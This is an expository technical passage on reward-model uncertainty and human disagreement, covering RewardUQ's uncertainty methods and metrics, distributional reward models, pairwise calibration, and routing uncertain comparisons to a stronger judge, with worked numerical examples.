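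Even a well-calibrated probability cannot distinguish the unfamiliar fault in a marine engine from the choice between red and green, since 50% is a reasonable prediction for both. An interval around each reward could distinguish them, because it should be wide for the engine fault and narrow for the colours.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing such intervals. Each method assigns each answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval runs from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant the developer chooses. The *RewardUQ* software returns the reward and both ends of the interval for every answer.

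An ensemble of small heads consists of 20 small neural networks trained on a frozen language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. The average of their scores is r, and the standard deviation is u. An extra term in the training loss can keep each head near its random starting point, so that the heads stay different. Another term pulls the scores towards zero, because comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, and two heads could otherwise agree on every preference but give very different scores.

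An ensemble of LoRA adapters also varies the inside of the language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable numbers to the model's layers and leaves the original numbers unchanged. *RewardUQ* trains eight such sets, each with its own scoring layer, and again uses the average and standard deviation of their scores. The members can differ in how they represent an answer and how they score it, but training them takes more computation.

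Dropout needs only one trained model, in this case an implicit reward model trained with DPO. It scores each answer 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the representation just before the final layer. If the score depends heavily on which part is switched off, u is large.

A Bayesian linear head gets its uncertainty from a formula. As in other scalar reward models, the reward is a weighted sum, r = θᵀz, where z is the frozen model's representation and θ is the list of weights. Many sets of weights fit the training data almost equally well, and the method approximates their distribution with a bell curve around the best set. This leads to

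u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes large weights.

For example, suppose z has two numbers and λ is 1. In each of 99 training pairs, the answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer represented by (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one represented by (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The training data contain no evidence about the second number, so an answer that depends only on that number gets an interval ten times as wide.

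Swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves H unchanged, so u depends on which answers people compared but not on which they chose. A thousand split votes narrow the interval just as much as a thousand unanimous ones. The full formula gives more weight to pairs with a close predicted outcome, but *RewardUQ* drops these weights to save computation.

Small heads and the Bayesian head share a weakness with Gleave and Irving's ensemble. If the frozen language model represents a padded answer much like a helpful one, every head inherits the mistake. All 20 heads may then give the padded answer a high score with a narrow interval around it.

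### Bounds on the predicted probability

Two reward intervals give a range for the probability that answer A beats answer B:

upper bound = sigmoid(highest r(A) − lowest r(B))

lower bound = sigmoid(lowest r(A) − highest r(B))

If A's reward is 2 ± 0.8 and B's is 1 ± 0.4, the gap lies between −0.2 and 2.2. The predicted probability is still 73%, but its bounds are 45% and 90%.

These bounds can be needlessly wide because they assume the worst case, in which one reward is too high and the other too low. Suppose that one head scores A at 3 and B at 2, and another scores them at 1 and 0. Both heads predict a 73% probability that A will win. But each reward has a standard deviation of 1.4 across the two heads, so with β = 2 the bounds are 1% and 99.9%.

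*RewardUQ* tests the bounds with a one-sided version of ECE, after sorting them into bins in the same way:

lower-bound error = Σ (|B| / n) × max(low(B) − freq(B), 0)

upper-bound error = Σ (|B| / n) × max(freq(B) − up(B), 0)

Here low(B) and up(B) are the average lower and upper bounds in bin B. If the upper bounds average 85% and the answers win 90% of the time, the bin's error is 5 points. If the upper bounds average 95%, the error is zero. On a symmetrized test set, the two sums are equal, because an upper bound on one answer's chance of winning gives a lower bound on the other's. *RewardUQ* therefore reports one number, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

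EBCE only penalizes bounds that are too tight. A model is useless if it gives every answer an interval so wide that each probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but its EBCE is zero.

Pan, Yang and colleagues address this by judging intervals on how often they contain the true reward and how narrow they are. Their method adjusts the intervals on held-out data until they contain, say, 90% of the rewards, and then gives preference to narrower ones. Unlike *RewardUQ*, it requires a numerical rating for each answer, which preference pairs don't provide. The 90% is only an average, so the intervals might contain nearly all the rewards for easy prompts and far fewer for hard ones. The researchers prove that the 90% rate also holds for individual answers as the data grow, but only under further assumptions. Both results assume that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but the policy's answers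 stop resembling them as training goes on, which is the problem the intervals are meant to solve.

### Confident answers and the ranking score

A more practical test checks whether the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. In the example above, A's interval (1.2 to 2.8) overlaps B's (0.6 to 1.4), so the prediction is unconfident. If B's interval were 0.9 to 1.1, the prediction would be confident, although the predicted probability would still be 73%.

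The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs in which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share in which it is confident and wrong. A ranking score combines them:

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

Here w is the pairwise accuracy, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much accuracy counts compared with confidence. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2.

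For a model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs, the denominators are 0.84 and 0.36 when α = 0.2. If the model is confident on 50 of the pairs it gets right and 5 of those it gets wrong, its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.456. The table compares this selective model with three others.

| Model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | RS, α = 0 | RS, α = 0.2 | RS, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
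| Selective | 80 | 50 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.456 | 0.450 |
| Confident on everything | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.600 |
| Very cautious | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.200 |
| Selective, but worse on the other pairs | 65 | 50 | 5 | 0.626 | 0.590 | 0.450 |

With α = 0.2, the selective model beats both the model that is always confident and the one that is never confidently wrong. This ranking seems sensible, though it depends on how the score weighs confident mistakes against confident successes. At 80% accuracy, a confident mistake lowers the score as much as 2.3 confident successes raise it, so confidence raises the score on any group of pairs that the model gets right more than 70% of the time. The selective model is right on 30 of its 45 unconfident pairs, or 67%, so becoming confident on them would lower its score.

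A developer may prefer a different trade-off. If a confident mistake does ten times as much harm as a confident success does good, the cautious model has the highest net benefit, 20, compared with 0 for the selective model and −120 for the always-confident model. Yet the ranking score places the cautious model last of the three. The ranking also depends on α, with the always-confident model first at α = 1 and last at α = 0.

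The fourth model exposes a more serious flaw in the score. It is confident on the same pairs as the selective model, with the same results, but it gets 15 more of the unconfident pairs wrong and still scores higher, 0.590 against 0.456. The formula divides confident successes by a number that grows with accuracy, so with the same confident successes, lower accuracy gives a higher score. Unless α is 1, a model can always raise its score by getting more of its unconfident pairs wrong. *RewardUQ* discusses related blind spots at α = 0 and α = 1, and reports accuracy separately, which is essential with this score.

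A model can also score high without useful intervals. If it shrinks all its intervals to zero width, every prediction without an exact tie counts as confident. At 90% accuracy, such a model scores 0.621, well above the selective model's 0.456. The ranking score is therefore most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

The score also depends on β, because wider intervals overlap more often. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A method might therefore score poorly because of a badly chosen β, even if it ranks the pairs correctly from most to least certain. Gleave and Irving's rank correlation avoids this problem, since doubling every uncertainty estimate leaves the order unchanged. But it cannot show whether the intervals have the right width, so a thorough test would include both measures.

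### What RewardUQ found

The experiments used three sets of preference pairs for training: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork set (77,000), and the set behind Tulu 3 8B (273,000). The models started either from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters built on Qwen 3. LoRA adapters and dropout take a lot of compute, so the team tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

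For each method, the team considered only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs, and chose the ones with the best ranking score. These limits ruled out badly calibrated models, and the ranking score penalized useless models that always predict 50% or have very wide intervals. The final results come from RewardBench.

The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it on models trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The small heads and the Bayesian head did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from plain Qwen 3, where LoRA adapters and dropout beat them. This makes sense because the small heads and the Bayesian head freeze the language model and depend entirely on its representation, while LoRA adapters and dropout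 can adapt it. The project's own summary, also titled *RewardUQ*, concludes that the starting model matters most.

Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they would have done better starting from a reward model. But Skywork-Reward-V2 had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and much of the benefit may come from this extra data. When the Skywork model is frozen, the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in its new head, which was trained on the much smaller datasets.

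Larger models had higher ranking scores, but the gains diminished with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident mistakes decreased.

Calibration was acceptable nearly everywhere, with an ECE generally below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04. This is less impressive because the team had selected settings for good calibration, and because Thies and colleagues use 0.1 as an example of a high ECE. Most of the smallest models' predictions were also near 50%, which makes a low ECE easier to achieve. The one unstable combination was the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the EBCE rose sharply.

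*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning so that differences in policy training do not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its results therefore show which methods score well on its measures, but not whether their intervals would prevent over-optimization or reduce the number of labels needed. *RewardUQ* also acknowledges that its ranking score may not capture everything that matters in use, and recommends testing more methods, model families and datasets.

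### One label per pair

All these calibration results compare predictions with a single label per pair, so a low ECE doesn't show whether the predictions could be improved. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, a model gives the response it scores higher a 60% chance of being preferred. In one dataset, 60% of people prefer that response in every pair. In another, everyone agrees on every pair, and that response is the better one in 60 of them. With one label per pair, the higher-scored response wins about 60 times in both datasets, and the ECE is close to zero. But the predictions are as good as possible only in the first dataset, since a better model could be right every time in the second.

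Confident-false rates have the same problem. In the first dataset, a perfect model would estimate the 60% exactly and have no epistemic uncertainty. Its intervals would have no width, so every prediction would count as confident, and about 40 of the 100 would be confident mistakes. With α = 0.2, its ranking score would be 0.113, much lower than that of the selective model, even though the selective model makes avoidable errors.

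RewardBench mostly contains pairs on which people should agree, so its results belong largely to the second case. A low ECE on this benchmark means the model's confidence matches its error rate, but is little evidence that the model predicts real disagreement well. ECE can even penalize a model for learning accurately from noisy raters. If people choose the better answer 75% of the time, a model that reproduces their choices will give that answer a 75% chance. On a benchmark that always labels the better answer as correct, the model is right every time but only 75% confident, so its ECE is 0.25. To separate disagreement from ignorance, a test needs several people's judgements of the same pair, so that it can compare the model's prediction with the share of people who prefer each answer.

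## The case for testing whether a model reflects disagreement among people

Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 prefer answer A. Pairwise accuracy ignores the split, but some researchers think the split is the correct target, so a good reward model should predict a 60% preference for A. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a reliable judge should recognise when people are evenly split, when a clear majority prefers one answer, and when everyone agrees. A policy trained only on the majority's choice always writes for the majority. If the reward model predicted the split, a chatbot could instead ask what the user wants, or offer two versions, when opinion is divided.

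Researchers who study other kinds of labelling already run such tests. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes the Learning with Disagreements competitions, which score models on how far their predicted distribution of labels is from the observed one. Such tests are harder to run on preference data because few datasets keep several people's votes on the same pair.

### How often people disagree, and why

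Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets whose makers had collected several votes per pair but published only the combined result. With the makers' help, the team released the individual votes. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing the better answer or a tie and marking any difference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The team counted a one-point difference in ratings as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

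A pair of answers has diverging preferences if raters disagree about which is better and at least one rater significantly prefers one of them. Preferences diverge in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer has at least one rater who significantly prefers it. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

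To find out why people disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
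| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and the raters disagreed about which answer was better. The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the text, without asking the raters for their reasons, and agreed only moderately with one another.

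### Wide gaps on divided pairs

An ordinary reward model can reflect disagreement among people only by scoring two answers closer together. To see whether models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, which predicts HelpSteer2's ratings directly, scored the answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides.

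The team concludes that the models separate answers about as strongly when people disagree as when they agree. That slightly overstates the result for this model, whose gap of 1.22 for disagreement is midway between its gaps for agreement and for ties. But the gap should shrink as disagreement grows, and it was wider for the most divisive pairs than for diverging pairs in general. Training on every vote instead of the majority's verdict did not solve the problem, because it also narrowed the gaps on agreed pairs, from 1.57 to 0.68.

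Language models used as judges behave much the same way. The judge tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on one, 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed and 42.6% of pairs they agreed were ties. It can evidently identify equally good answers, but it doesn't call ties more often when people disagree about which answer is better. This can distort comparisons of chatbots. Among 50 especially divisive prompts from WildBench, a test built on real conversations, 21 led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance in all 21 cases.

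### Giving each answer a spread as well as a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. The distribution represents the different scores that an answer would get from different people, or from raters with different instructions. In the simpler version it is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

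P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's mean is 1 point above B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A will win 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction is 64%. The spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it should remain however many people vote.

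A theorem about ordinary Bradley-Terry models shows why a single score may not be enough. Given unlimited pooled votes on every pair, such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This ranking can contradict the majority's preference between two answers. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority of 60% prefers A to B, but A wins 60% of its comparisons overall while B wins 70%, because B gets 40% against A and 100% against C. The reward model therefore scores B above A and wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

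To test whether their method notices hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Raters of one half had instructions to choose the more helpful answer, and raters of the other half the more harmless one. The reward model did not know which instruction applied. The measure was

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances),

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together, so mixing the instructions had the expected effect. A second version of the method, which predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The value 0.53 thus means mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other. A developer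 can compare r² across datasets with the same kind of model, but no particular value shows that a dataset has hidden context.

The spread of an individual answer is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine how large the spread is. To fix this, they add two coarse labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 1, an answer that 98% of people find acceptable and 2% find good has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. If 69% find it acceptable and 31% find it good, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1. In the experiments, however, another reward model or a language model supplied these labels, so the resulting spread may not match the spread of human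 opinion.

Zhang and colleagues get similar help from the strength of people's preferences. They assume that a rater calls a tie if the two answers' scores differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a significant preference if they differ by more. They train the model to match the share of raters who gave each verdict. When two answers have the same mean score and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of raters significantly preferring A and 23% significantly preferring B. An ordinary reward model would predict a 50% chance that a rater prefers A in both cases, as it does for the rainbow colours and the short and long explanations.

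### AUROC, a test of detecting disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models can identify divisive pairs, meaning those on which people significantly disagree. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen divisive pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

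Suppose a model gives disagreement scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two divisive pairs, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three agreed pairs. A divisive pair can be matched with an agreed one in six ways. The divisive pair has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An ordinary reward model has no disagreement score, so the team treated a small gap between its two rewards as a sign of disagreement. For the models that predict a mean and a spread, the score rises with the spread and falls with the gap. For the model that predicts the share of raters who would give each rating from 1 to 5, the score is the chance of getting both a 1 and a 5.

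| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Mean and spread, trained as by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
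| Mean and spread, trained on strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model's AUROC is 0.16 higher than that of the best Bradley-Terry model the team trained, with little or no loss of accuracy. The sizes of the reward gaps were useless for finding disagreement. AUROCs slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs are divisive, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.04.

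The gain is real, but the detectors are still weak. Given one pair that divides people and one that people agree on, the best MultiPref model would identify the divisive pair about 62 times in 100. AUROC depends only on the order of the disagreement scores. A model could get a perfect score of 1 while predicting a 95% majority on every pair that splits 60 to 40, so a test of whether it reproduces the split needs to compare the predicted shares with the actual ones.

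### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose such a comparison for an ensemble of reward functions. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour an answer should equal the share of people who do. The calibration error is the average of

(share of reward functions that favour A − share of people who favour A)²

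over all pairs. If the reward functions have different weights, their shares are weighted too.

When 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a single reward function can only favour one answer. Its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it favours A and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it favours B. Five equally weighted reward functions have no error if three favour A and two favour B. The same five also have no error on another pair, where people split 80 to 20, if four of them favour the more popular answer.

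Pairwise calibration counts only which answer a reward function scores higher. A Bradley-Terry model that scores A 0.41 points above B predicts that people will prefer A 60% of the time, but pairwise calibration treats it as one reward function that favours A. Halpern and colleagues justify ignoring the size of the gap by what happens in training. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write either answer. If the penalty for drifting from that starting point has a weight of 1, training on this reward makes the policy write A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. So when the penalty is weak, even a perfectly calibrated single reward model can produce a policy that almost always writes the answer the majority prefers.

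A developer with several reward functions can train a policy on each. A chatbot could then present answers from all the policies, let the user choose one, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

### What pooled votes can and cannot determine

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble of reward functions can come close to the right shares. If each function copies the preferences of one of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair where a share p favours A is p(1 − p)/k. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions are enough to keep it to 0.01. No efficient method can find an ensemble that matches the shares perfectly, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

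Another theorem shows that a developer can remove extreme outliers, which are reward functions that almost everybody would reject, from a well-calibrated ensemble without raising the error too much. But the definition of an outlier depends on how often even the best reward function disagrees with a random person. On MultiPref that happens at least 37% of the time, so almost nothing can qualify as an outlier, and the theorem offers little protection on data this divided.

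Pooled votes also cannot be used to identify the groups of people who produced them. Suppose half of the users prefer short answers to long ones and half prefer formal answers to casual ones. One group might want short, formal answers and the other long, casual ones, or one might want short, casual answers and the other long, formal ones. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so an ensemble built for either population would be perfectly calibrated for both. A member of such an ensemble may therefore not represent any actual user.

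The same problem arises when there are more than two answers. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. If all six possible rankings are equally common, each answer is the favourite of a third of the people. If half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, then B is nobody's favourite. An ensemble can therefore match every pairwise share and still be wrong about which answer people would choose from the three. Halpern and colleagues note that only richer data, such as full rankings, can show which they would choose.

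### Results on four datasets

The team built its ensembles one reward model at a time, starting from Llama 3 8B. Each new model learned to correct the remaining error, and the team then adjusted all the weights. The experiments used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries averaging 7.6 votes per pair, and PersonalLLM, where ten existing reward models supply the votes.

On all four, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve, even an ideal one that always favours the majority's answer. The gains tapered off at around six models. This shows that a few imperfect models can reflect a split that one model's ranking cannot express, but not that they predict vote shares better than the probabilities from a single Bradley-Terry model trained on those shares.

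The ensemble's members ranked answers differently, but not always in ways that look like different values. On whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members each ranked a cautious, neutral answer first among 100 candidates. These answers differed mainly in length, tone and emphasis.

### The limit set by few raters

A test of vote shares has to estimate the true share from a few votes. If 60% of all users prefer A and four of them vote, the observed share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The table shows how a model that correctly predicts 60% would do.

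| Votes for A | Probability | Squared error of a 60% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 3% | 0.360 |
| 1 of 4 | 15% | 0.123 |
| 2 of 4 | 35% | 0.010 |
| 3 of 4 | 35% | 0.023 |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.160 |

If 60% of people prefer one of two responses and a model predicts that share exactly, its average squared error against the votes of four people is still 0.06, the variance of the observed share (0.6 × 0.4 / 4). All four voters agree on about one such pair in six. A tester would need about 96 voters to measure the share on a single pair with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

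Halpern and colleagues prove that having few raters adds the same amount to every model's expected error, so comparisons between models remain fair on average. But detecting small differences between models takes many pairs. Suppose that people overall split 60 to 40 on every pair in a test, and that each pair has four votes. A model that always predicts 65% would beat one that correctly predicts 60% about a fifth of the time with 50 pairs, but almost never with 1,000. A whole benchmark may therefore be large enough to detect an error of 5 points, but a small category within it, such as safety prompts, may not be.

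Li and colleagues avoided the shortage of raters by simulating them. Gemini 2.5 Flash voted ten times on each of 1,000 test pairs, playing a randomly chosen persona each time. This lowers the noise to at most 0.025, but the votes reflect how one model represents differences among people.

The team also compared two ways of improving Gemma 2 9B's probabilities: temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant, and training the model with a reward based on the Brier score. Temperature scaling gave the lower ECE (0.083 against 0.088), but the trained model was closer to the vote shares, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.084. A developer who looked only at ECE would have chosen the method that reproduces disagreement less well.

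Training seems to need fewer votes per pair than testing does. The model trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each predicted the vote shares more accurately than the one trained on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each (error 0.097 for the latter). But the training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

### Diffusion Reward Models

Vote shares on pairs of answers show how many people prefer each answer, but not how opinions of each one are distributed. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, compares whole distributions of ratings. Its reward model works like an image generator, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a set of plausible ratings remains. Repeating this, usually 32 times, gives a distribution that, unlike a bell curve, can have several peaks, for instance one for readers who liked an answer and another for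 those who disliked it.

The test uses the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, and three measures of the distance between predicted and actual ratings, where lower is better. Wasserstein distance is how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the actual ones. If half the raters give 1 and half give 3, a prediction that everyone will give 2 is off by 1 point. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual share for each rating, and Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart.

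| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Dataset's overall distribution, for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| A single rating | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model is best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it does worse on two of the three than a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every answer. The comparison also lacks a model that predicts a separate bell curve for each answer, so it can't show whether predicting several peaks works better than predicting one.

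The predicted distributions follow disagreement among raters to some extent. For helpfulness, the model predicted several peaks for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings, compared with 37.6% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. Treating several peaks as a yes-or-no sign of disagreement gives an AUROC of about 0.63, similar to the best results of Zhang and colleagues on a somewhat different task.

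The human ratings are weaker evidence that opinion has several peaks than they seem. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that the ratings form separate clusters for 28% of the answers, but with so few raters, clusters can easily arise by chance. Suppose opinion of an answer has a single peak, with 40% of people giving it 2, 20% each giving 1 and 3, and 10% each giving 0 and 4. Ratings from three randomly chosen people would still have a gap, such as 1, 3 and 3, about 40% of the time.

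### When disagreement is error

One objection is that raters also disagree because they are tired, misread the instructions or miss a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes this noise from signal, which is disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. A reward model should not reproduce noise. Suppose everyone would prefer the correct answer on reflection, but each rater picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The votes would split 90 to 10, and a pairwise-calibrated ensemble would give a tenth of its weight to reward functions that favour the wrong answer.

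It is unclear how much of the disagreement is noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) interprets the findings of Zhang and colleagues to mean that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the cases. But the errors in Zhang and colleagues' list of causes are mistakes in the answers, which two careful people may weigh differently. The list has no category for careless raters. If somebody clicked the wrong button when comparing a short answer with a long one, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

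*RE-PO* (2025) treats disagreement as a sign that some raters are unreliable. It estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters and uses these estimates in training. For a policy built on Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The gain suggests that some votes are more useful than others for raising this win rate. However, a language model picks the winners on AlpacaEval, and a rater with sincere but unusual tastes would also look unreliable. Giving that rater's votes less weight might lead to answers the language model prefers without removing any error.

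Asking the same people again would help distinguish differences in taste from slips, since people with a settled taste should make the same choice twice, while a slip usually would not recur. Collecting votes from more people doesn't settle the question, because a 10% rate of slips stays at 10% however many people vote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or stable differences between individuals. The result can help a developer decide whether to combine the labels, personalise the model or predict a distribution.

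Reproducing disagreement may be the wrong aim even when the disagreement is sincere. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested or sensitive issues, it is often safer for a chatbot to answer neutrally or refuse than to mirror the population's views.

The target also depends on whose votes count. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, although their votes ranked six language models in the same order. It estimates an 86% probability that disagreement of this size would change a ranking of ten models. A reward model that matches the crowdworkers' vote shares may therefore be badly calibrated for experts. Even a model that matches the vote shares of a whole population can be wrong about each user in it.

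## Do better uncertainty scores lead to better decisions?

Developers want uncertainty estimates so they can act on them. They can send a doubtful comparison to a stronger judge, give a doubtful reward less weight in training, or draw extra answers to a question the policy will probably get wrong. Researchers disagree about whether to test the estimates themselves, with calibration and similar measures, or the decisions based on them.

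*RewardUQ* grades the uncertainty estimates alone, partly because running the whole training pipeline for every method takes a lot of compute. But this kind of grading may reward something the decision doesn't need. For example, a developer who wants to double-check the most doubtful tenth of all comparisons only needs the estimates in the right order, while one who has to decide how many answers to sample needs the actual probability of success.

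### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with a slower, more accurate judge. The reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on 6,766 preference pairs, reads two answers together and predicts the difference between their rewards. If its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, compares the answers instead.

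The uncertainty comes from a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which estimates how far a pair is from the training data. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer of the network can stretch its input, which helps to preserve distances between pairs in the model's internal representation. The last layer turns this representation into 4,096 numbers, φ, using fixed random weights and a cosine. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a first estimate of the gap, g. After training, one more pass through the data gives the uncertainty:

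u = √(1 + λφᵀS⁻¹φ), where S = τI + Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, p is the predicted probability for each pair, and λ and τ are constants. The formula is similar to the one for the Bayesian linear head, except that φ describes a pair of answers and the sum keeps the weights that *RewardUQ* drops. u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles many training pairs and larger for less familiar pairs. The model's final prediction is g/u. If g is 2, the predicted probability is 88% when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4.

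Whether a pair goes to the judge depends only on u. A prediction near 50% is not enough reason to send it, because people may be divided, and Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help little in that case. The judge should therefore get the marine engine example but not the choice between red and green.

As a baseline, the team sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
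|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9% (RewardBench) or 11% (RM-Bench) | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24% or 27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43% or 44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

As expected, random routing raises accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of calls to the judge. Routing by uncertainty does better at every call budget. On RewardBench, using uncertainty to choose 9% of pairs for the judge yields 38% of the improvement from sending it every pair.

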